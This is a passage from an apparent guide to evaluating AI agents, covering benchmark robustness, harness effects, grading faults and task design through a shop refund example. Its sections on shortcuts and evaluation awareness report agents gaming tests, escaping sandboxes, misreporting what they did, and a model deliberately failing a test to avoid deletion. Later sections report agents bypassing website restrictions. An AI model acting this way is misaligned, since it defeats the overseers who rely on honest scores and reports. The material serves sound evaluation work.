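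Later work on e-mail assistants suggests that the kind of rewording also matters. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests in ten styles while keeping the facts and the intended result the same. A model judge checked whether each version still asked for the same thing. Two of the researchers independently labelled 120 versions on the same question and agreed every time. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Terra on two tool-use benchmarks.

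| Style of request | ToolTalk, conversations completed | WorkBench, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect (a hint, a stated need or an observation) | −22.4 points | −10.7 points |
| Formal | −13.9 points | −12.2 points |
| Casual | −4.0 points, not significant | −0.4 points, not significant |

The robustness ratio for indirect requests, calculated with the Princeton formula, is about 0.57 on ToolTalk and 0.88 on WorkBench. WorkBench also offers a fixed set of tools, so a limited choice of actions doesn't make an agent robust to every rewording. Casual typing did little harm to performance, much as on τ-bench.

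Agents given an indirect or formal request mostly left out actions they should have taken, but did not take significantly more wrong ones. The customer whose headphones "came in two pieces" might get a sympathetic reply but no refund, and a grader that checks only for forbidden actions would pass that response.

Tests with simulated customers can overstate how well an agent handles real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared language models with real people in the customer's role on τ-bench. Agents succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The models volunteered details early, in polished sentences. A human customer returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when asked for identification, and later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was.

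The developer's own wording also affects scores. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) added a few instructions to a tool-calling benchmark's default system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request). Such changes could raise scores at least as much as further training of the model did. If two research groups use different system prompts, a difference in their scores may come from the prompts.

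### Loud and quiet tool faults

The good results for tool faults depend partly on which faults the researchers chose. In the Princeton experiment, 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures, all of which produce an explicit error. According to the published pseudocode, the code that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. About one fault in ten persists after all three retries and reaches the agent, so the agent gets an error on roughly 2% of its calls. In a run of ten calls, it has about a one in five chance of encountering a fault.

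Agents are less likely to notice a faulty tool result when it looks plausible. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected one fault per run into 24 multi-step tasks and recorded whether six models treated the result as a problem. The models reported a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. The baseline for both figures is 26.8%, the share of runs without an injected fault in which the models also reported a problem. Telling the agent to check each result made no difference.

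In the shop example, `fetch_policy` might return a refund limit of $140 instead of $100 without raising an error. Following that limit, the agent would approve a $120 refund. It can't detect the mistake if it has no other source for the limit, which is another reason to enforce the limit in the code of `process_refund`.

Kraishan tested small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and newer models may detect more. However, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that how an agent failed depended more on the type of fault than on the model. It injected nine types of fault into tools that worked on real files, databases and a local web server. In the worst cases, the agent reported a specific result that it had never obtained.

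Fault tests also need repeated runs without faults. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, but two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Recovery was clearly below that baseline only when a tool was completely removed (39.9%). Without the baseline, ordinary variation between runs would have looked like damage from timeouts.

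### Would a better model make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that the measure would be redundant for a perfect model, which would always be consistent and could truthfully report full confidence. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

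When an agent solves nearly every task in a benchmark, measuring its outcome consistency separately adds almost no information. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a well-known set of coding tasks and found that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained. An agent with that average success rate must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.976.

An agent's accuracy on the original wording of a task doesn't measure its robustness to other wordings. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 90.7% of the WorkBench tasks as written, but its score fell by more than ten points when the requests became indirect or formal. Even a nearly perfect score on a fixed set of prompts, tools and servers doesn't show how the agent would perform with others.

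### The same model in different harnesses

Dan and colleagues also measured the effect of the harness. They ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks, with the same time limit and no internet access. The mini-swe-agent harness gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

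| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness hardly affected the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 but moved Inkling's by 7.5 points. Scores near 100% leave little room for differences, so harder tasks might have separated the harnesses more. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with almost the same accuracy.

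Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger gaps. He compared a simple loop with two harnesses that plan before acting, using five models and three attempts per question. On GAIA's middle difficulty level, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points. That figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had a different set of tools, so planning may not explain the whole difference. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this.

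An elaborate harness does not always help. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. On this measure, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no significant difference between Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a basic loop, or between GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own harness. On SWE-bench Pro, however, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that Claude Code gave the same Opus model a lead of nearly ten points.

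The evidence for customer service is thin. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the harness setting on 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, and one model's success rate moved by as much as 27 points, or four tasks. Chance alone moved a single run's success rate by 13 points, so none of the differences between harnesses was statistically significant.

Harnesses can also affect how an agent fails. Vats and Golev (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that each harness had its own typical failures, largely regardless of the model. Agents in OpenCode, for example, tended to idle until time ran out.

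### Memory limits and network access

The computer that runs the test can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of server errors. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's servers enforced that amount as a strict limit and shut a task down as soon as it went over, whereas the leaderboard's servers allowed brief excesses.

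Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all.

| Limit | Runs that failed because of server errors | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and most of the runs they kept from crashing would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while server errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent had started to solve tasks in ways that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing many software libraries, which works with generous limits but exhausts the memory under tight ones. Other models write the mathematics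 from scratch and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours some models over others.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic advises test designers to state both the guaranteed amount of memory and the limit at which the server stops a task. It also advises readers to distrust leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match. Its engineers noticed that pass rates also changed with the time of day, possibly because the model responds more slowly at busy hours, but they have not measured this.

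Internet access can affect an agent's benchmark results more than memory does. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### When the model or the data changes

Some model names refer to a fixed version, and others to whatever version the provider currently offers. Starace fixed the versions where he could but notes that Google's preview models don't allow it, so anyone who repeats the evaluation later may be testing a different model. Rerunning an old test suite after each known update reveals some of these changes, and evaluators have to monitor live runs to catch the rest.

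Repeating the same test isn't enough when a company's data changes. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) is built around support agents whose company keeps revising its policies. A coding agent reads the company's documents and chats, builds the support agent, and then updates it through five rounds of changes. After each round, the researchers recalculate the correct result for every earlier ticket under the new rules and report separately on tickets whose rule is new, changed or unchanged.

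When the refund limit falls to $75, the agent needs the same three groups of test cases. A refund request for the $84 headphones now tests whether the agent has dropped the old rule. A request for a $40 cable tests whether the update has broken something that used to work, and a request under a newly added gift-card policy tests whether the agent has learned that policy. A single average score could hide the fact that the agent still pays refunds under the old limit.

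Across 15,571 conversations, most failures occurred even though the support agent already had the rule it needed, so an up-to-date policy is not enough by itself. But agents that worked from compiled notes handled changed rules far better than agents that searched the raw documents, and they cost half as much to run.

### What a score has to state

Dan and colleagues publish each result with the model, reasoning effort and harness that produced it. Vats and Golev also ask for token use and response times. A usable statement for the refund agent could look like this, with invented entries:

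| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 75% of 200 tasks, plus or minus 4 points, with five runs per task |
| Model | Name, dated version, reasoning effort and temperature |
| Harness | Version 4.2, with its system prompt and tool descriptions |
| Limits | 20 steps and ten minutes per run; 2 GB of memory guaranteed, 6 GB at most; no internet access |
| Data | Refund policy of 1 March and a fresh copy of the test database |
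| Requests | Written by staff; 66% passed when rephrased as hints |
| Tool faults | 72% passed with one timeout per run, 58% with one wrong value |
| Grading | A script that checks the refund record |
| Cost | 40,000 tokens and 50 seconds per run on average |

Most of these entries only need to be written down. The rows for requests and tool faults need extra runs, which the shop should use to test changes it expects to encounter. Customers will certainly hint and ramble, so the shop should test rephrased requests first. A comparison of two agent versions under identical conditions may not hold under different conditions. For example, the version that performs better with 6 GB of memory could perform worse with 2 GB.

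## Offline evals: prepared tasks run before release

Each task in an offline eval has a known starting state and graders that the developer chose before the run. The eval runs outside live use, so mistakes do little harm. If the refund agent pays out $8,400 instead of $84, the shop resets its test database and looks for the fault.

If the new version passes 79% of the shop's tasks and the old version 75%, and the gap is larger than the noise, the result shows only that the new version is better at these tasks in this environment. It doesn't predict how many real customers will get the right refund, because a suite rarely contains requests in the same proportions as customers send them. Developers collect awkward cases because they learn little from easy ones.

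The mix of requests can even reverse a comparison. In this invented example, half of the suite's requests are ordinary and half are awkward, while 95% of live requests are ordinary.

| Version | Passes, ordinary requests | Passes, awkward requests | Score on the suite | Score with the live mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 95% | 55% | 75% | 93.0% |
| New | 93% | 65% | 79% | 91.6% |

The new version scores higher on the suite but would serve real customers slightly worse. The shop can see this by reporting the two groups separately and weighting each by its share of live requests. The last column still depends on the prepared tasks in each group resembling what customers send, which only live data can confirm.

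### From a complaint to a task

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, but many teams put off building a suite because they think they need hundreds. A team that has not launched yet can use the checks it already makes by hand before each release. After launch, it can draw more tasks from its bug tracker and support queue, and should start with the failures that hurt users most.

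A complaint needs more work before it can serve as a task. Suppose a customer ordered headphones and a cable, reported that the headphones were broken, and got a refund for both. The shop could turn that complaint into the following task.

| Part of the task | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting state | One delivered order with headphones at $84 and a cable at $12; no refunds |
| What the customer knows | The order number, the e-mail address, and that the headphones arrived in two pieces |
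| What the customer wants | Money back for the headphones; the cable works |
| Required outcome | One processed refund of $84 |
| What must stay the same | The payment for the cable, the customer's address and all other orders |
| Reference solution | The tool calls, with their arguments, that produce this outcome |

The row on what must stay the same follows advice in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for people who write or use agent benchmarks. A grader that checks only the refund would miss an agent that also changed the customer's address. Under the same checklist, the answer key should also include every end state that a correct run could reach, such as $84 in store credit if the shop would accept that.

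Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a run and could pass the task themselves. "Resolve the complaint appropriately" fails this test because one support manager would expect a refund and another a replacement. The shop can fix the task by stating in the policy that customers with damaged goods may choose either one.

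The agent must also be able to find out everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found a typical gap in which the task doesn't say where to save a script but the tests look for it in one particular place, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

Task writers overlook such gaps because they already know the solution. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) calls this "solution fixation" and observes that reference programs, which usually come from working code, tend to be more complete than the instructions. Its automated audit, BenchGuard, starts before any agent has run. It identifies what the instruction requires, then checks whether the reference program does that correctly and whether the grading script measures the same thing. Next, it looks for contradictory or missing requirements and for faults in the environment, such as a wrong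 file path. If one repair would resolve several findings, BenchGuard reports them as one.

A reference solution that passes every grader shows that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one answer, but that answer may still be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of tasks in which a system applies written rules, found some errors that occurred in both the program that generated the reference answers and the replay used to check them. The shop would have this problem if one script with an outdated restocking fee calculated both the expected refund and the refund in the reference solution. The two amounts would match, but both would be wrong. Somebody should use the written policy to work out a sample of the answers by hand.

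Trial runs expose some of the remaining faults. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task in all of 100 runs, the task is usually broken. Ten failures in a row are much weaker evidence, since an agent with a 26% success rate would fail ten straight runs about 5% of the time. Either way, the developer has to read the traces to find the cause.

### Cases where the agent should hold back

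An agent that refunds every request would score 100% on a suite containing only valid claims. The shop also needs test requests that the agent should turn down, such as a claim made after the return window, a demand for $140, or a claim from a customer who fails the identity check. It also needs requests that don't call for a refund, such as a customer asking when the money will arrive.

A suite that tests only whether a model searches when it should will give a high score to a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic ran into this problem with web search in Claude, so the team included both questions that need a search, such as today's weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Finding a balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the eval.

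Matched pairs make such tests sharper because the two cases differ only in the fact that should change the decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, pairs points where the agent should stop because the evidence is invalid with points where it should continue. In an audit of 60 such decisions, experts working blind confirmed the benchmark's label in 39 of 40 "stop" cases but only 16 of 20 "go" cases. The "go" cases may be harder to label, though 20 is a small sample. By the audit's estimate, the agents' reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the "stop" decisions they reached, with an interval from 31% to 61%.

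When the correct action is to refuse a request, an agent can pass the task by doing nothing. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks contain a request that the agent can't grant, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and on those tasks the grader passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that returns empty replies passes all of them and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by a working agent based on GPT-4o.

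If 60 of the shop's 200 tasks call for no refund, an agent that does nothing will score 30% on the same kind of grader. The shop should run such an agent once to measure this baseline. It can then require more for a correct refusal, such as reading the policy and telling the customer why the claim failed. Separate scores for valid and invalid claims also help, because an overall score of 75% may not show that an agent has become too generous or too strict.

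### The test environment and the simulated customer

The clean environment each run starts in should also stay the same from month to month. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing it when the benchmark is released. OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, relied on live websites. Changes to the sites' layouts and addresses broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one leading open-source agent's overall Chrome score by 28 points.

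The agent itself should have the same harness, prompts and tools as the one that customers will meet.

A conversation also needs someone to answer the agent's questions. A fixed script can't answer unexpected ones, so developers usually have a second language model play the customer. This simulator receives the customer's facts and wishes, as in the table above, but not the expected outcome. It can make mistakes, such as inventing an order number, accepting a replacement when it was told to request a refund, or ending the conversation before the agent has issued the refund. In each case the grader counts the simulator's mistake as the agent's failure.

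Simulators can also make a task too easy, as the comparison with real people on τ-bench showed. The shop can check for this by comparing simulated and real conversations on measures such as message length, the number of turns before the order number appears, and how often the customer doesn't know the answer. Staff can then play the customer in a few dozen runs. If the agent passes 80% of tasks with the simulator and 65% with staff, the simulator is probably making the tasks too easy, although a gap of that size could be due to chance if there are too few runs.

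The simulator is part of the test conditions, so a new simulator model can change the score even if the agent stays the same. After such a change, the shop has to rerun the old version of the agent on the new simulator before comparing it with the new version.

### Capability suites and regression suites

Developers use offline evals for two purposes that need different tasks. A capability suite measures what the agent can do, so it should contain tasks that the agent often fails. A regression suite checks that the agent can still do what it did before, so its pass rate should be close to 100%. If the shop's agent improves from 20% to 35% on disputed deliveries but falls from 99% to 95% on simple refunds, the shop has a regression to investigate despite the progress. Averaging the two suites would make both changes harder to see. Anthropic reports that Descript, which makes video-editing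 software, runs them separately.

As the agent improves, tasks that it now passes reliably can move from the capability suite to the regression suite. The shop needs a strict rule for moving them, because an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will pass it five times in a row about 33% of the time. If five passes are enough, some of these unreliable tasks will move over and later cause false alarms when they fail at their usual rate. The shop should confirm each candidate with new runs that weren't used to select it.

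Moving the easiest tasks out of the capability suite also lowers its score, even though the agent is no worse. To compare two versions of the agent, the shop has to score both on the same tasks.

A suite is saturated when the agent passes every task that can be passed. As the agent nears that point, large improvements raise the score only slightly. Suppose 10 of 200 tasks are so faulty that no correct run can pass them, which puts the ceiling at 95%. If the old version passes 180 tasks and the new one passes 188, the score rises only from 90% to 94%, but failures on the valid tasks drop from ten to two.

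Saturation can also hide progress on work that the suite doesn't test. Qodo, a company that makes code-review tools, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's evals used short coding tasks attempted in one go. The model's gains were on longer and more complex work, so Qodo built a new eval to measure them. A saturated suite can still catch regressions, but developers need harder tasks to measure improvement. Anthropic suggests writing some for features that the agent can't handle yet. When a new model comes out, running those tasks quickly shows which features have become possible.

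### When the eval is wrong

Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults in the test. The grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, the 53-point gain can't be attributed to the repairs alone.

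Such faults cancel out in a comparison of two agents only if both agents react to them in the same way. In METR's time-horizon benchmark, some tasks told the agent to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Claude models lost points by following the instruction, while models that ignored the stated target did better. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* also cites an audit of systems that turn questions into database queries, in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

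Some answer keys omit good solutions that an agent might find. In a flight-booking task from τ2-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test writer had planned, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

Faults are common even in widely used benchmarks. Rabanser and colleagues left 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks out of their reliability study because of known errors. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. They checked for task validity, which means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, which means the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The table shows the size of some errors,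 including one from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that the researchers repaired separately.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The grader passes an agent that does nothing when the request is impossible | An empty agent scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | The agent can overwrite the files that contain the tests | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
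| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers fed to a program but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a delay command in a log, not for a delay | 32.5 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low |

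The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what a useless or dishonest agent could score. They don't mean that published results were wrong by that much. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from checks on the work of real systems, so they are better evidence about actual scores. All these figures describe the benchmarks as of mid-2025.

Audits from 2026 concentrate on runs that the grader marked as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorted 150 such runs from five benchmarks into four groups: the agent failed, the grader rejected a good result, the task was broken, or the evidence was inconclusive. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) similarly audited a data engineering benchmark and concluded that the benchmark's faults made agents look less capable than they were.

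Sorting failures this way takes judgement, but people can do it consistently. In *ELT-Bench-Verified*, one data engineer classified errors in 660 columns of data, and annotators then classified a random sample of 50 as a check. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It was 0.851 on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault, and 0.755 on which of 14 error types applied.

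An audit that covers only failures can only raise the score. Suppose the shop's agent passes 150 of 200 tasks. Staff read the 50 failures and find ten in which the agent was right, so they correct the score from 75% to 80%. They then read 30 of the 150 passes and find two in which the agent was wrong. At that rate, about ten of the 150 passes are false, which brings the estimated score back to 75%. The shop has to read traces from both groups, even if only a sample of each.

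### Shortcuts

An agent can also pass a sound task without doing the work. Claude did this by reading the version history left by earlier attempts, and in SWE-Lancer an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes. If the refund agent can open the folder of expected refunds, a correct amount no longer shows that it understood the policy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for such behaviour in its cybersecurity evals. The agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to go outside those limits at least sometimes. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often,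 which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train their models.

A language model read the traces and flagged the attempts, and AISI treats the counts as a lower bound because the model may miss some. Asking the agents isn't a substitute for reading the traces, because their answers did not reliably disclose what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff therefore read the traces by hand before publishing a capability score, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated the published results.

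A faulty task can lead a model to take shortcuts. In one AISI test, a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems.

Once the shop has found the shortcuts, it has to decide how to count them. Suppose the agent passes 150 of 200 tasks, six of them by reading the answer file. Counting those six as failures gives 72%, and leaving them out gives 144 of 194, or 74%. Neither figure shows whether the agent could have solved the six tasks without the file. The shop can find out by blocking access to it and running them again.

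### Tasks the model already knows

A model may have seen a task and its answer during training, a problem known as contamination. It can then pass from memory and fail a similar task that it hasn't seen. If a share c of the tasks is contaminated, the agent passes those at a rate q, and it passes new tasks of the same kind at a rate p, then

score = (1 − c) × p + c × q

If 20% of the tasks are contaminated and the agent passes 95% of those and 70% of the rest, its overall pass rate is 75%, although it would pass only 70% of new tasks. Contamination also distorts a comparison between two models if only one of them was trained on the tasks.

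Public benchmarks are most at risk of contamination, because people post their tasks and solutions online. Zhu and colleagues include measures against contamination in their checklist. A private suite is safer, and the shop can test for memorisation by changing names, prices and dates so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. If the price of the headphones changes from $84 to $67 and the agent still refunds $84, it didn't get the amount from the order.

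Developers can produce much the same effect without a leak. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions until all 50 tasks pass, the instructions may fit those tasks better than customers' requests in general. A second set of tasks that nobody consults while changing the agent gives a fairer score, but that score gradually becomes less fair if the team keeps using it to choose between versions.

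### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A customer called Test User with order number 12345 makes the test obvious, but subtler signs may be enough. If the agent then behaves differently, the score doesn't reflect how it behaves with real customers.

A model that suspects a test might follow the refund policy more carefully, which would make its score too high. It might also perform below its ability. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

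According to IAPS, AISI's testing found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A developer who searches the traces for phrases like "this looks like a test" would therefore miss most cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

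A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so recognition alone doesn't distort the score. To find cases where Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test did affect its behaviour, Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored how far that awareness had shaped what the model did. The judge connected awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a score for the effect.

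These figures come from tests of how a model behaves and may not carry over to routine refund requests. The shop can still run the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with realistic names, dates and order histories. If the pass rates differ, the signs affect the score. Matching rates could mean either that the signs have no effect or that the agent recognised both versions as tests.

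### Realism and isolation

A more realistic environment makes the score a better guide to live use, but also gives the agent more ways to do harm. Until recently, AISI gave agents internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

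Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 October, describes how Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the cut will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

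Isolating an agent in a sandbox (a closed test environment) changes its score. It removes shortcuts, such as the published solutions that one model copied from GitHub in SWE-Bench Pro. It also keeps conditions stable, so a result from March remains comparable with one from June. But it removes legitimate help too, so an agent that normally looks up software documentation online may fail in the sandbox and succeed in live use. Scores from before and after a cut in access are therefore not directly comparable, even if the tasks are identical.

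Offline evals are least realistic for research agents, because their job is to find current information. A developer can give them a saved copy of the relevant web pages, which keeps the answers stable but leaves out the irrelevant and unexpected results of a real search. The copy also goes out of date. An agent that correctly reports last year's price from it might do badly on a live site where the price has changed and three pages disagree.

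The refund agent needs less of the outside world. The shop can connect it to a copy of the order database, a payment service in test mode and a mailbox that no customer reads. The main danger is that the test service accepts every refund immediately, so the suite never shows what the agent does when a customer's card has expired or the bank takes two days to respond. The shop can collect such responses from the real service's logs, remove the customers' details, and have the test service return them.

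## Workflow-level grading: outcome, path and procedure

Tests of ordinary software also require someone to specify the acceptable result in advance. This is harder for an agent, because a run can end acceptably in several ways and can also reach a good result by unacceptable means. The shop knows that the headphones customer should get $84, but it also wants the agent to check who is asking, tell the customer the truth and leave other orders alone. Workflow-level grading therefore covers both the outcome and how the agent reached it.

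### One refund, four verdicts

Suppose the agent reads the refund policy, pays out $84, and only then verifies the customer's identity. The identity matches. The agent sends the confirmation and tells the customer the money is on its way. How this run is graded depends on what the grader checks.

| Object of grading | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Final message | Does the agent's closing statement resolve the complaint? | Pass: it politely reports an $84 refund |
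| Outcome | Is the environment in the right state? | Pass: the database holds one $84 refund and no other change |
| Path | Did the agent take the same steps in the same order as the reference solution? | Fail: the reference verifies the identity first and reads the policy second |
| Procedure | Did the agent obey the rules that every acceptable path must obey? | Fail: it paid before it knew who was asking |

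The customer was genuine, so the outcome is fine. But an agent that pays before checking whether the customer is genuine will eventually pay a thief, and an outcome grader will detect the problem only if a test task includes a thief.

This run fails on both path and procedure, but the two grades can differ. If the agent had read the policy, verified the identity and then paid, it would have broken no rule, yet a grader that requires the reference order would still fail it. A path grader can also be too lenient. In the run where the agent carried on after the payment service returned an error, it called the right tools in the right order. A grader that compares only tool names would pass that run, although the customer got nothing.

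Step-level diagnosis locates a fault, in this case the call to `process_refund` in the second step, while other graders judge the whole run. A run can still recover from a bad step. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, an answer in an evals FAQ, recommends first treating the agent as a black box and deciding whether it met the user's goal, then examining individual steps in the workflows that fail most often.

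### The case for ignoring the path

Anthropic advises that grading what an agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. Many test designers want to check that the agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, but Anthropic considers this too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate.

A harmless change to the software can break a path test, just as it can break a unit test. This can happen if the shop merges `verify_identity` and `fetch_policy` into one tool, for example. Path matching also gives developers a bad target, because an agent can raise its score by copying the test writer's habits, and a more capable model may lose points for skipping a lookup it didn't need.

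Outcome grading has a milder form of the same problem, because somebody still has to list the acceptable outcomes. The loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found on τ2-bench led to an end state that wasn't in the answer key, so the run would have failed even if the grader had ignored the path. If the airline objects to the loophole, it should rewrite the policy. Until then, failing the agent for using the loophole penalizes it for breaking a rule it was never given.

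*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a case from τ-bench in which a simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to move it to another date, then to add insurance. The policy forbade all three, and the agent refused each time. It then offered a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed. The customer simulator accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The grader checked for an unchanged database, so it passed the run but would have failed it if the agent had made the booking the customer approved.

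### Alternative endings and partial credit

One remedy is to accept several end states. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and ordering it. Each case has several required outcome groups. A group contains one or more end states, and a run satisfies the group by reaching any one of them.

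For the headphones, one group could accept either a card refund or store credit, and another could require a confirmation. Groups cover only the alternatives that somebody thought of. BABA-Bench has 319 required end states in 310 groups, so at most nine groups contain more than one option. Task designers can add good solutions they missed when they find them in failed traces, but then they must regrade the earlier runs of every agent they want to compare.

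Anthropic argues that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund should score higher than one that fails immediately. The usual way to give this partial credit is to set checkpoints, intermediate results that a grader can test separately. For a request to find homes in Berkeley under $1 million and schedule viewings, *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* suggests testing whether the agent extracted the search terms correctly, retrieved relevant listings, checked availability and sent the calendar invitations. Checkpoints are less rigid than a set path because the agent can take any steps to reach them.

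However, an average of partial scores can mislead. Suppose the shop grades three hypothetical agents, awarding 25 points each for finding the order, verifying the customer, reading the policy and processing the refund.

| Agent | What it does | Average score | Refunds paid correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completes three tasks in four and fails the fourth at once | 75 | 75% |
| B | Completes every step except the refund, every time | 75 | 0% |
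| C | Completes every step except the identity check, every time | 75 | 0% |

One broken tool call could explain all of B's failures, so B may need only a small repair, and partial credit helps the shop see that. But customers get nothing from B, and C is dangerous. The shop should report the share of fully completed tasks next to the partial score. It should also treat the identity check as a gate, meaning that a run fails if the agent doesn't do it, instead of as one item worth 25 points.

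### Successes that break the rules

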